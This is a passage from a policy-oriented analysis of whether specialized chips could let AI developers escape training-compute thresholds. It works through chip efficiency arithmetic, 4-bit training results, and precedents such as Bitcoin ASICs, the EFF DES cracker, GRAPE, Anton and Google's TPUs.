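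Removing both the 11% and the 17.9% would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.4, or less if the two figures overlap. The rest is mostly arithmetic and the chip's background power, which a custom chip also needs.

A test chip described in Dally (2023) seems to be an exception, but much of its advantage comes from lower precision. It performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule, against 9 trillion for the H100, but it works in 4 bits and the H100 figure is for 8. By the square rule, that accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of less than three partly reflects favorable test conditions, since half the inputs were zeros and the chip ran at its lowest voltage. That voltage presumably goes with the slowest clock speed in the chip's range of 152 to 1,760 megahertz. If so, matching the chip's own top speed at that voltage would take almost twelve times as much silicon. The chip is also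 designed for inference, measures 0.15 square millimeters, and has none of the memory or links that a training chip needs.

### Amdahl's law and the roofline model

A faster arithmetic unit speeds up only the part of a job that consists of arithmetic. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the result. If a share *p* of the running time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

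1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, models a transformer that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% waiting for memory and 10% on short delays. Moving the chip from a 12-nanometer to a 3-nanometer process would make the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast. If nothing else changed, the transformer would run 2.5 times as fast (1/(0.36 + 0.64/14.5)). The article's figure is 2.9 because its model also reduces the short delays.

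The roofline model shows when memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed. A chip can run no faster than the lower of two limits, which are its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte it moves to or from memory. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 3.4 trillion bytes per second, so it needs to perform about 290 operations per byte to reach its peak arithmetic speed.

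Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip has to move at least 6*n*² bytes, so it can do at most *n*/3 operations per byte moved. When *n* is 2,048, that is 683 operations per byte, which is enough for an H100 to run at its full speed of about 1,000 trillion operations per second. A custom chip with ten times the arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth, 3.4 trillion bytes per second, would be limited to about 2,300 trillion operations per second (683 × 3.4 trillion). It would therefore be 2.3 times as fast as the H100 instead of ten times. The gain would be closer to tenfold for larger matrices.

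Inference for a single user is at the other extreme. The chip performs two operations with each two-byte weight it reads, or one operation per byte, so it reaches only a third of a percent of its peak speed. Putting the weights right next to the arithmetic circuits can make single-user inference enormously more efficient. Training has much less to gain from that design because it processes thousands of tokens at once and reuses each weight for all of them.

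### "The Accelerator Wall" and later tests of it

Past gains from specialization look larger than they were, because custom chips also got better transistors. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) separates the two effects. It uses the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much faster a chip should be from its manufacturing process, size and power alone. It then divides each chip's actual gain by that estimate and attributes the resulting ratio to specialization.

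Custom Bitcoin-mining chips improved 510-fold in about four years, with better transistors accounting for a factor of 307 and specialization for 1.7. Custom video decoders became up to 64 times as fast, but the best of them used their transistors slightly less effectively than the baseline chip. On five benchmarks from three video games, GPUs became four to six times as fast over six years, with specialization contributing a factor of between 0.95 and 1.44. Neural networks were an exception, with specialization improving results on reprogrammable chips by up to a factor of six in a few years. In a summary for the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe these returns as still improving.

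The factor of 1.7 compares early mining chips with later ones, so it leaves out the much larger gain from the first move from CPUs to custom chips. That gain was roughly a thousandfold, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff stress that such a jump happens only once. How much specialization can still add for AI depends on whether AI chips have already made that jump.

Most of the efficiency gain from specialization seems to have been achieved already. According to Dally (2024), the peak inference speed of Nvidia's chips rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years. Smaller number formats contributed a factor of 32 and complex instructions about 12.5, while better manufacturing contributed only 3, and larger chips and skipping zeros contributed 2 each. This is the reverse of the Bitcoin pattern, because Nvidia started from a graphics chip and specialized it step by step. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*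 (2023), a survey of 47 AI chips, similarly reports a roughly tenfold gain from moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units.

*Defying Moore* makes the most serious case that the remaining gain is larger. It criticizes *The Accelerator Wall* for not treating deep learning concretely, and it simulates a specialized chip, Galileo, on the older 12-nanometer process. Across a standard set of benchmarks, Galileo trained 2.2 times as fast as an A100 and was six times as power-efficient. It was 1.1 times as fast as an H100 and three times as power-efficient. If the simulation is right, a country without access to the newest factories could still build competitive chips.

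The benchmarks favor Galileo because they consist largely of older, smaller models, such as image classifiers, which leave a GPU's matrix units idle much of the time. On BERT, the only language transformer among them, the H100 trained faster than Galileo. The article reports an average of 1.9 picojoules per operation for the H100 and 0.53 for Galileo. But at the article's own ratings of 350 watts and 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a fully busy H100 would use only 0.46. Galileo's efficiency advantage therefore comes mainly from idle GPUs, and large training runs give GPUs much more matrix work.

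Galileo is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is built on an older process. The article's scaling figures imply that a 5-nanometer version would use about 0.23 picojoules, half as much as a busy H100. The same calculation gives a factor of 3.5 over the older A100, which is built at 7 nanometers. So the efficiency advantage of a specialized chip seems to have shrunk from a factor of about 3.5 to about 2 in one GPU generation. These are rough estimates from a simulation of a single chip, but the factor of 2 is not far from the 1.4 that the energy measurements give.

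Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) find in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* that chip area is becoming the main limit on custom chips. To keep improving at past rates over the coming manufacturing generations, chips would need at least 78 times the area and would cost at least 117 times as much to make. They suggest making accelerators slightly more general again. If they are right, future gains will depend even more on how much advanced silicon a company can buy, which would help a regulator that monitors chip factories.

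### What training needs beyond inference

An inference chip can leave out much of what training requires. Each training step involves three matrix multiplications per layer, one forward and two backward (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*). Inference needs only the forward one.

The backward pass uses each layer's input again, so the chip has to store these inputs, called activations. Nvidia's largest Nemotron model has 108 layers and a width of 8,192. With those dimensions, storing a single 16-bit input per layer for one text of 8,192 tokens takes 14.5 gigabytes, and real layers have several inputs. Developers can discard activations and recompute them later, but that requires extra operations.

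The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, needs still more memory. With the widely used Adam method, a typical setup stores a 16-bit weight, a 16-bit gradient, a 32-bit copy of the weight and two 32-bit running averages for each parameter, or 16 bytes in total. Training a model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes 1.6 terabytes, the full memory of 20 H100s, before counting activations. Running the finished model in 8 bits takes 100 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s.

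Training also needs a wide numerical range, because gradients can be thousands of times smaller than the weights they change. If rounding consistently shifts them in one direction, the errors build up over trillions of tokens. Developers therefore round gradients up or down at random so that the errors cancel out on average. A training chip needs circuits to do this.

Fast links between chips are just as necessary. In the Singapore lecture, Dally said that some networks connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. After each batch of training data, the chips have to combine their weight updates. Nvidia's switches add up these updates themselves, which halves the traffic.

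The last need is freedom to change the algorithm, which is the hardest for a narrow chip to meet because chips take years to design and model architectures change faster. The 8-billion-parameter model that Agrusa and colleagues trained has only four attention layers, the defining part of a transformer, and 24 layers of a newer kind called Mamba-2. A chip built around attention would have been poorly suited to it. However, *The Configuration Wall* (2025) shows that each setting added to make an accelerator more flexible lowers its attainable performance unless the software compensates.

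A training chip can therefore drop graphics functions, 64-bit arithmetic and much of the hardware for scheduling unrelated tasks, but these parts use little energy while a GPU multiplies matrices. The chip still needs large memory, fast links, some high-precision arithmetic and a fair amount of programmability.

### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Smaller number formats gave GPUs their largest single gain, so the most obvious way to beat GPUs is a chip designed for even smaller formats. Training in 8 bits is now routine. Agrusa and colleagues list several methods for transformers, including some that use integers, so it matters somewhat in practice that the European definition doesn't mention integer arithmetic.

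Training in 4 bits worked at large scale in 2025 and 2026. Most of these results use NVFP4, an Nvidia format in which small blocks of 4-bit numbers share a scale factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model's error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout training, and it did slightly worse only on coding.

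The largest reported 4-bit training run is in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, and it trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is 6.6 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of the European threshold. For comparison, Nvidia switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points and continued for 74 billion tokens, rather than repeating the whole run in 16 bits. The 4-bit version's error was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the 16-bit copies.

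None of these models trained entirely in 4 bits. Nvidia kept the last 15% of the network and several other components in higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens, even with their best method. Keeping some work in higher precision reduces the speedup. If 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit and 15% of the work stays in 16 bits, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.15 + 0.85/4) ≈ 2.8.

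That breakdown appeared only after about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, and Agrusa and colleagues warn that short tests can't show whether a method will keep working. A company that wanted to design a chip around a 2-bit format would first have to run large experiments on existing hardware. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would already require approval for a test of that size.

All of these results come from GPUs. Nvidia's current generation, Blackwell, has 4-bit matrix units, so a custom 4-bit chip has no advantage over it in number format.

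### Three gains applied to a run of 10^26 operations

According to slides from NVIDIA (2025), a 100-megawatt data center can run 45,000 H100s in 1,400 racks. At 30% of their peak speed, these chips would complete 10^26 operations in 87 days. The table shows what custom chips would need to finish in the same time if each performed 2, 5 or 50 times as many operations per second as an H100, used the same power and cost the same $5.60 per hour. The table leaves out the cost of designing the chip.

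| | H100 | 2-fold gain | 5-fold gain | 50-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 45,000 | 22,500 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Racks | 1,400 | 700 | 280 | 28 |
| Power for the site | 100 MW | 50 MW | 20 MW | 2 MW |
| Rental cost | $520 million | $260 million | $105 million | $10 million |

A twofold gain is plausible, based on the scaled comparison with Galileo, and a company could achieve it by combining lower overhead with better use of the chip's peak speed. But it would barely change who can train such a model or how visible the run is. An ordinary upgrade from H100s to Blackwell GPUs brings at least as much. The same 100 megawatts can power 42,500 Blackwell GPUs, each with about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, for a total gain of about 2.4 times.

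A fivefold gain in efficiency is out of reach without smaller or simpler number formats. A chip that used no energy on instructions or data movement would gain a factor of 1.4, and running at 100% of its peak speed instead of 30% would add another factor of 3.3. Together these give a 4.7-fold gain, but no real chip could achieve it, because it would have to train models without ever waiting for memory or other chips. Dally (2024) expects improvements in number formats, skipping of zeros and data movement to bring another tenfold gain in efficiency over time, so a fivefold gain may well be possible in some years. However, GPU makers would adopt the same improvements, which would shrink the custom chip's lead over contemporary GPUs.

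The fiftyfold gain is the one that would defeat monitoring, because 28 racks drawing 2 megawatts could fit in an ordinary commercial building. To cut energy use fiftyfold, even a chip with no overhead would have to do its arithmetic with about a thirty-fifth of the energy that arithmetic uses now. By the square rule, that would require going from 8 bits to fewer than 2. Training already breaks down when every layer uses 4 bits.

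## What custom chips did in other fields

In several fields, custom chips have outperformed general-purpose hardware by a factor of a hundred or more. The twofold gain that seems plausible for AI training looks suspiciously small by comparison. Most of the difference arises because the custom chips were usually compared with processors that nobody had adapted to the task. In gravity simulation, custom chips lost their lead once GPUs became easy for scientists to program.

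### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a series of numerical puzzles, and the first to solve each one receives new coins. A miner takes a short summary of recent transactions, adds an arbitrary number and runs the result twice through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into an unpredictable 256-bit output, or hash. If the hash falls below a target value, the miner wins; otherwise, the miner tries another number. The attempts are independent, so any number of them can run side by side. Each pass through SHA-256 consists of 64 rounds of 32-bit additions, bit rotations and logical operations, and it needs almost no memory.

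Bitcoin miners began with CPUs in January 2009 and over the next four years moved to GPUs, then to FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure), and then to ASICs. Most of the figures in the table come from *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017). The CPU figure comes from *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018), and the last row uses the efficiency range in *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (TheEnergyMag, 2026). The baseline throughout is AMD's Radeon HD 7970, a 28-nanometer graphics card.

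| Hardware | First use in mining | Hashes per joule (AMD 7970 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | January 2009 | 0.2 |
| GPU | September 2010 | 1 |
| FPGA | June 2011 | up to 5 |
| First ASICs, 130 nm | January 2013 | 40 |
| ASICs, 16 nm | mid-2015 | about 4,000 |
| Newest ASICs | 2025 | about 20,000 |

(Taylor puts the 16-nanometer chips at 8,000 times the efficiency of GPUs. But the same article makes them 100 times as efficient as the first ASICs and those 40 times as efficient as the AMD card, which gives 4,000.)

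Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that most of the improvement after 2013 came from better transistors. Better transistors don't explain the jump from GPUs to custom chips, since the first ASICs were made with a process several generations older than the GPU's. Xie and colleagues also modeled a mining server with ASICs made on the same 28-nanometer process as the AMD card. The server drew 0.51 watts for every billion hashes per second, compared with 419 watts for the GPU, so the change of design alone made mining about 820 times more energy-efficient.

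Taylor estimates that the Bitcoin network's capacity grew to match that of 3.2 billion high-end GPUs. A regulator who tracked GPU sales would have missed nearly all of that capacity.

Hobbyists paid for the first custom Bitcoin-mining chips. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that already sold FPGA miners, took orders in June 2012 for ASIC machines that it said would produce 20 to 50 times as many coins per dollar as GPUs. It collected more than $250,000 on the first day toward the roughly $500,000 cost of masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print a chip's circuits. Three founders started ASICMiner in China a month later, partly to keep Butterfly Labs from controlling the currency, and raised about $160,000 by selling shares on an online exchange. A third company, Avalon, sold 300 machines in advance at $1,299 each and delivered the first on January 30, 2013. ASICMiner had its own machines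 running two weeks later, seven months after its founding.

A few people with a few hundred thousand dollars and an outdated factory process beat the best GPUs 40-fold. If someone could do the same for AI training, compute thresholds would be seriously undermined. ASICMiner's founders also originally planned to sell no hardware and run every chip in their own data center. An AI company with a far better training chip could do the same, and its chips would then not appear in sales records.

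These chips worked, but manufacturers' promises about them were less reliable. Butterfly Labs' design drew four to eight times as much power as the company had expected, and customers waited until late 2013 for their machines. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) collected manufacturers' targets that pointed to 5.5 joules per trillion hashes by the end of 2025. That year's new machines reached only the low teens of joules per trillion hashes, according to TheEnergyMag.

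The small companies did not lead for long. Taylor counted more than 37 ASIC projects by 2017. Two of them, HashFast and CoinTerra, went out of business after a rival's 55-nanometer chip proved more energy-efficient than their 28-nanometer ones. By June 2024, Bitmain had 82% of the market, MicroBT 15% and Canaan 2.1%, according to a Cambridge Judge Business School survey of 46 mining firms. The school attributes the lack of competition to the capital, expertise and foundry access that a newcomer needs. Chip makers have also moved into mining. TheEnergyMag predicted in *Arms Race Flips* (2025) that three of the five largest publicly traded miners might soon run machines designed by them or their affiliates. Governments can regulate three manufacturers more easily than three dozen startups, but the jump in efficiency took about a year and came before the market consolidated.

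### The DES cracker

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, broke a message encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977. A DES key is 56 bits long, so an attacker can try all 2^56 keys, about 72 quadrillion. EFF connected an ordinary PC to a large array of custom chips, which tested 88 billion keys per second and found the right one after 56 hours. The machine took less than a year to build and cost under $250,000. Most of that money went into one-time research and design, according to a project description on the website of the chip company Rambus, so a second machine would have cost much less.

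EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key in 56 hours, which is only enough time to test a quarter of the possible keys at 88 billion per second. At that speed, testing every key takes 9.5 days, and finding the right one takes 4.7 days on average. Six months later, the same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs on the internet together broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

The breaking of DES is the closest precedent for specialized hardware proving an official assumption about computing power wrong. US officials had said that governments could not read DES messages, or that doing so would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers and months of work. That was roughly right for general-purpose computers, since the previous record was 39 days on tens of thousands of machines. But the officials wrongly assumed that an attacker would use such computers.

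Custom chips also made the attack easy to hide, because it could run on a privately owned machine instead of many computers across the Internet. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie remarked at the time that "vast Internet collaborations cannot be concealed" and so could not be used against real secrets. Monitoring of AI clusters also relies on large computations being conspicuous.

The demonstration mattered for export rules because the United States at the time limited the encryption its companies could sell abroad, usually to a 40-bit key. From 1997, companies could also export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key. This policy was defensible only if 56-bit keys were enough to protect customers, and EFF showed that they were not. In September 1998 the Clinton administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products,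 and in January 2000 it lifted most of the remaining limits on key length. Software companies had lobbied for these changes for years, so the DES cracker was at most one cause.

EFF undermined the reasoning behind the export rule, but nobody used the machine to get around such a rule, which is the kind of failure that worries people about AI. The custom chips also didn't reduce the number of keys an attacker has to test, which averages 2^55 on either a PC or a DES cracker. An estimate of the operations needed to break DES would therefore have been right in 1977 and still right in 1998, while the estimates in dollars, months and numbers of computers failed. A training-compute threshold also counts operations, so custom chips don't make it inaccurate, but they can invalidate assumptions about who can afford to cross it.

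Encryption was much easier to repair than a compute threshold would be. Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work, so moving from a 56-bit to a 128-bit key multiplies it by 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, which is more than any custom chip can offset. If a new chip is ten times as fast as its official rating, a government has to cut its cluster limit tenfold to cap actual computing power at the same level, which brings many more owners of ordinary GPUs under the rule.

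### GRAPE and the simulation of gravity

Astronomers built special machines to simulate gravity before they had digital computers. In 1941 Erik Holmberg simulated two interacting galaxies with 74 light bulbs, using light in place of gravity because both weaken with the square of distance. *A pilgrimage to gravity on GPUs* (Bédorf and Portegies Zwart, 2012) notes that almost 20 years passed before digital computers could run a comparable simulation. The light bulbs performed no operations that a compute threshold could count, so they are an early example of the problem of regulating analog machines.

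A small group of astrophysicists at the University of Tokyo designed the GRAPE ("gravity pipe") chips. Simulating a star cluster requires calculating the pull of every star on every other star. For *N* stars, each step involves about *N*² forces but only *N* positions to load, so a chip can do a lot of arithmetic on little data. The group built the force formula into the chips' circuits and left everything else to an ordinary computer. The first machine, GRAPE-1, matched a Cray supercomputer at a ten-thousandth of the cost, according to *Hierarchical N-body simulations with auto-tuning for heterogeneous systems* (2011).

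GRAPE-4, which the group completed in 1995 for about $2 million, had a peak speed of 1.08 trillion FLOP/s. *High-Performance Special-Purpose Computers in Science* (Fukushige, Hut and Makino) compares it with ASCI Red, the first general-purpose computer to offer similar performance, which cost around $50 million and arrived two years later. In real simulations, GRAPE-4 sustained roughly 40% to 60% of its peak speed, more than the 30% that developers typically get from an H100 in training.

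GRAPE-4 was the first computer to exceed a trillion FLOP/s, but this speed did not count in the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, which is based on a linear-algebra test, LINPACK, that GRAPE-4 could not run. A chip rule based on a benchmark would similarly miss chips that could not run the benchmark, whereas a rule based on peak arithmetic speed would have covered GRAPE-4.

Fukushige and colleagues give two reasons for their success. Nearly all the transistors in a GRAPE chip did arithmetic, while most of those in a CPU directed the flow of data. And a small group could hardly compete with large companies at designing programmable processors, but it had "essentially no competition" in designing a chip for one function.

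Competition then came from the video game industry. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that made GPUs usable for science, and astronomers soon had programs that matched GRAPE's efficiency. *Young massive star clusters* (2010) reports that GPUs had reached a price-performance previously offered only by GRAPE. By 2014, according to *Dynamical Processes in Globular Clusters*, GPUs were well ahead of the older GRAPE machines in both speed and value. Scientists could switch easily because programmers had written software that let a GPU stand in for a GRAPE board. Meanwhile, chip production had become too expensive for a single research group.

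GRAPE's fixed design had been a handicap even before that. Astronomers had known since 1973 of a faster method that updates the pull of nearby stars often and the pull of distant ones rarely. GRAPE could not restrict its calculation to chosen neighbors, so the ordinary computer had to calculate their pull and could become the bottleneck.

GRAPE's workload resembles AI training more closely than mining or code-breaking does, because multiplying large matrices also takes a lot of arithmetic on comparatively little data. But GPU makers already exploit this for AI, so a newcomer would start in roughly the position GRAPE was in after 2007.

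### Anton and the simulation of molecules

D. E. Shaw Research, a private company, builds the Anton supercomputers, which simulate how the atoms in proteins and other biological molecules move. Shaw, Dror and colleagues say the first Anton made simulations of around a millisecond possible for the first time, a roughly 100-fold advance. Shaw and Moraes (2021), in *Anton 3*, report that the third generation can simulate 100 microseconds of motion per day for a million atoms, more than 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer then available. *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023) reports a 460-fold lead over general-purpose supercomputers for a system of 2.2 million atoms.

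GPUs had not caught up with Anton by 2023, when The Next Platform (2023) still placed it ahead of the largest general-purpose supercomputers on the one problem it was built for. The published speed comparison predates the H100, so the gap may be smaller now.

Anton probably kept its lead because its simulations consist of a huge number of tiny steps that have to happen in order. At a typical 2 femtoseconds per step, simulating 100 microseconds takes 50 billion steps. To finish them in a day, the machine has to complete one every 1.7 microseconds, including all communication between its chips. Adding more GPUs to an ordinary supercomputer doesn't help much at that pace, because they would spend most of their time waiting for data from each other.

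Training has far fewer steps and much more work in each. A run on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million has 1.25 million steps. Over 90 days, that is about one step every six seconds, which is long enough for GPUs to keep their arithmetic units busy. Anton's greatest strength would therefore help little in training.

Anton was also expensive. David Shaw, a billionaire hedge fund founder, had spent two decades on the project by the time *Anton 3 Cracks Molecular Dynamics* (Jani, 2021) described its third chip. That chip has 528 programmable cores alongside its 528 fixed-function units, so even a machine for a single scientific problem needed a lot of flexibility. Money and talent don't guarantee success, either. The Japanese institute Riken built a similar chip, MDGRAPE-4, which *On the Feasibility of FPGA Acceleration of Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2018) describes as less successful.

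### Coins designed to resist custom chips

The designers of several cryptocurrencies newer than Bitcoin changed the mining puzzle to try to keep mining on ordinary computers. These coins are the closest thing to an experiment on what custom chips need, because the purpose of mining stays the same while the demands on the hardware vary.

Litecoin's puzzle requires a small working memory for each attempt. In models by Xie and colleagues, which count hardware, electricity and other running costs, Litecoin ASICs beat GPUs by a factor of 155, compared with 1,057 for Bitcoin. The memory requirement reduced the ASICs' advantage about sevenfold, but GPUs were still far behind because a designer can put that much memory on the chip.

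Monero's first puzzle needed 2 megabytes of memory per attempt, which also fits on a chip. In March 2018 Bitmain announced a Monero machine that was dozens of times as efficient as a GPU. Monero's developers changed the puzzle within weeks, and the network's total computing rate promptly fell by more than half. Bitmain had not yet delivered machines to customers, so somebody had almost certainly been mining with custom chips in secret. The developers could respond quickly because they controlled the puzzle, but they had not recognized the hidden hardware even though the network's total computing rate is public.

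Ethereum's puzzle, Ethash, resisted custom chips better, taking away most of their advantage even though it failed to keep them out. Each attempt reads 64 randomly chosen blocks of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in total, from a dataset that started at about 1 gigabyte and kept growing, which was too large to store on a chip. A GPU that reads 256 billion bytes per second can therefore make at most 31 million attempts per second, however fast its arithmetic is. A custom chip faces the same limit, and its maker has to buy much the same memory. Bitmain's first Ethash machine, in 2018, was barely more efficient than a well-tuned GPU. By 2022, when Ethereum abandoned mining, the best custom chips were two to three times as efficient as GPUs.

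Monero's developers went further in November 2019 with RandomX. Each mining attempt runs a randomly generated program that mixes whole-number and floating-point arithmetic with branches and uses about 2 gigabytes of data. Running arbitrary programs well takes a CPU, so a custom chip designer can remove little. Bitmain released a RandomX machine in 2023, but it was only slightly more efficient than a good desktop processor.

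### What large gains require

Bitcoin mining and DES cracking share four conditions that favor custom chips: the algorithm stays fixed for years, the arithmetic is simple, there is little memory traffic, and the work splits into independent parts. GRAPE and Anton meet these conditions less fully. The history of GRAPE suggests that a fifth condition, that the rival hardware was not already specialized for the job, matters at least as much.

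| Condition | Bitcoin | DES | GRAPE | Anton | Large-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed algorithm | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Simple arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Little memory traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Independent parts | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Unspecialized rivals | Yes | Yes | Until 2007 | Yes | No |

Four successes are weak evidence for a list of five conditions. Historians of computing remember these machines because they worked, and the builders made many of the comparisons themselves, so a typical custom-chip project surely gains less. Successful owners may also keep quiet, which would bias the evidence in the other direction. EFF called its machine the first *unclassified* hardware for cracking DES, and the people who secretly mined Monero with custom chips never announced it. The evidence on memory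 is the strongest, because the advantage of custom chips shrinks across cryptocurrencies as the memory requirement grows.

AI training comes closest to meeting the condition on arithmetic, because most of its computation is matrix multiplication. Its algorithm is only partly fixed, since developers can change their number formats and model architectures whenever they like, while Bitcoin's users would all have to agree to replace SHA-256.

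In training, memory traffic is a modest obstacle and memory capacity is a large one. A Bitcoin chip works on an 80-byte block header, while training a 100-billion-parameter model takes at least 1.6 terabytes of memory. A custom training chip therefore needs the same kind of expensive memory as a GPU, as an Ethash miner did.

Training work splits well within a batch but not across batches, because the chips have to combine their results after each batch. Xie and colleagues explicitly limit their cost models to many independent jobs and exclude single, tightly connected computations. A training run is a computation of this excluded kind. Anton overcame this obstacle with custom links, but at great expense and for a problem that GPUs handle unusually poorly.

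Training clearly fails the condition on rivals, and another result from Xie and colleagues indicates how much that matters. In their model, custom chips for neural networks beat GPUs by a factor of 199, a gain like the one in Bitcoin mining, but the GPU in that comparison was Nvidia's K20X from 2012, which had no matrix units. The custom design would have drawn 7.7 watts for every trillion operations per second. An H100, which anyone can rent, draws 1.3 watts for the same throughput, based on about 1.25 kilowatts for the chip and its share of the data center's equipment. That makes it about six times as efficient as the custom design. Better manufacturing explains part of the improvement, and specialization explains much of the rest. When Xie and colleagues compared actual training costs on Google's TPU and on Nvidia's V100, the first GPU with matrix units, the TPU's advantage was a factor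 of about two.

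## Custom chips now used for AI training and inference

Custom chips already train some of the most capable AI models, and at the end of 2025 they supplied about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. Laws count operations on these chips the same way as operations on GPUs, so a developer can't avoid a training-compute threshold by using them. Chips designed only for inference are a harder case, because most would train large models badly or not at all but can do much of the other work that goes into a new model.

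### Google's TPU

Google put its first TPU into service in 2015. It multiplied 8-bit integers and could run models but not train them. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) presented it at a computer-architecture conference. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, the chip had 29 times the throughput of a CPU on neural networks and 80 times the energy efficiency.

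As with GRAPE and the early Bitcoin chips, the comparison was with hardware that nobody had adapted to the task. In 2017 Google released its second TPU, which could train models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* shows Google as a provider of training hardware from that year. To make training possible, Google had to add floating-point arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory and fast links between chips. The redesign took about two years, which suggests how much warning regulators might get if a maker of inference chips decided to adapt them for training.

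The table compares later custom chips with the H100, using shipment data from Epoch AI. Speed means peak 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | First shipped | Speed (H100 = 1) | Rated power | Speed per watt (H100 = 1) | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 700 W | 1 | $25,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | 0.46 | 540 W | 0.6 | $13,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 0.93 | 380 W | 1.7 | $4,400 |
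| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 0.67 | 500 W | 0.9 | $5,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.77 | 700 W | 0.8 | $26,000 |

The TPU v6e is the most efficient of these, but it came two years after the H100. Leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so two years of ordinary progress should roughly double efficiency. Nvidia's B200, with 2.5 times the H100's speed at 1,000 watts, is about 1.75 times as efficient as the H100. On paper, then, Google's more specialized design has no energy advantage over a GPU of the same age.

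Per unit of speed, however, the v6e costs less than a fifth as much as the H100. Part of the gap arises because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the TPU price is what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, while the H100 price is what Nvidia's customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Two years of falling prices account for a further factor of about 1.7. A company large enough to design its own chips can therefore cut the price of an operation much more than its energy use, so its training runs get cheaper but remain about as easy to detect by monitoring power use.

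SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argues that the newest TPUs deliver much more performance than competing chips for the total cost of owning and running them. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive told investors one of the latest TPUs is comparable to or better than Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU, but Broadcom sells that TPU.

In April 2026, Google Cloud announced the eighth generation of TPUs, the first to consist of two distinct chips. One is for training and the other for inference, according to Ars Technica's *Google unveils two new TPUs designed for the "agentic era"* (2026). This split would help an inspector if the inference chip couldn't train models, but Google designed that chip to run models well, not to prevent training.

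### Leading models trained on custom chips

Google trained Gemini 3, released in November 2025, entirely on TPUs, according to IntuitionLabs. The technology journalist Jérôme Marin writes that Google also trained earlier Gemini models on TPUs, but that few people noticed because those models were seen as far inferior to OpenAI's. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on various benchmarks.

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and says this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip. In April 2026 it reported using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. By the speeds in the table, one million Trainium2 chips are as fast as about 670,000 H100s. If they all worked on one model at 30% of their peak speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in six days.

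Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on a mix of Trainium and Nvidia chips, according to Hugging Face, and the Chinese company Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on a mix of Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend. In 2025 Huawei trained its own Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual formula, that took 6 × (1.35 × 10^11) × (1.32 × 10^13) ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold.

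A model's operation count is about the same on TPUs, Trainium or Ascend chips as on GPUs, and neither the European nor the American state laws exempt those chips. Compute thresholds are often described as rules about general-purpose GPUs, but that description is out of date. Of the four claims behind the worry, the second and third are true of these chips, since companies can obtain them and train competitive models on them. The first is false because the laws cover them.

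Custom chips make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's figures. A hardware-based estimate requires knowing the type of chip, which developers often don't disclose. Hugging Face points out that Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed models. The share whose developers disclosed it directly is even lower. A regulator can get around this if it has the power to demand records, which journalists and foreign governments lack.

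### Shares of the world's computing capacity

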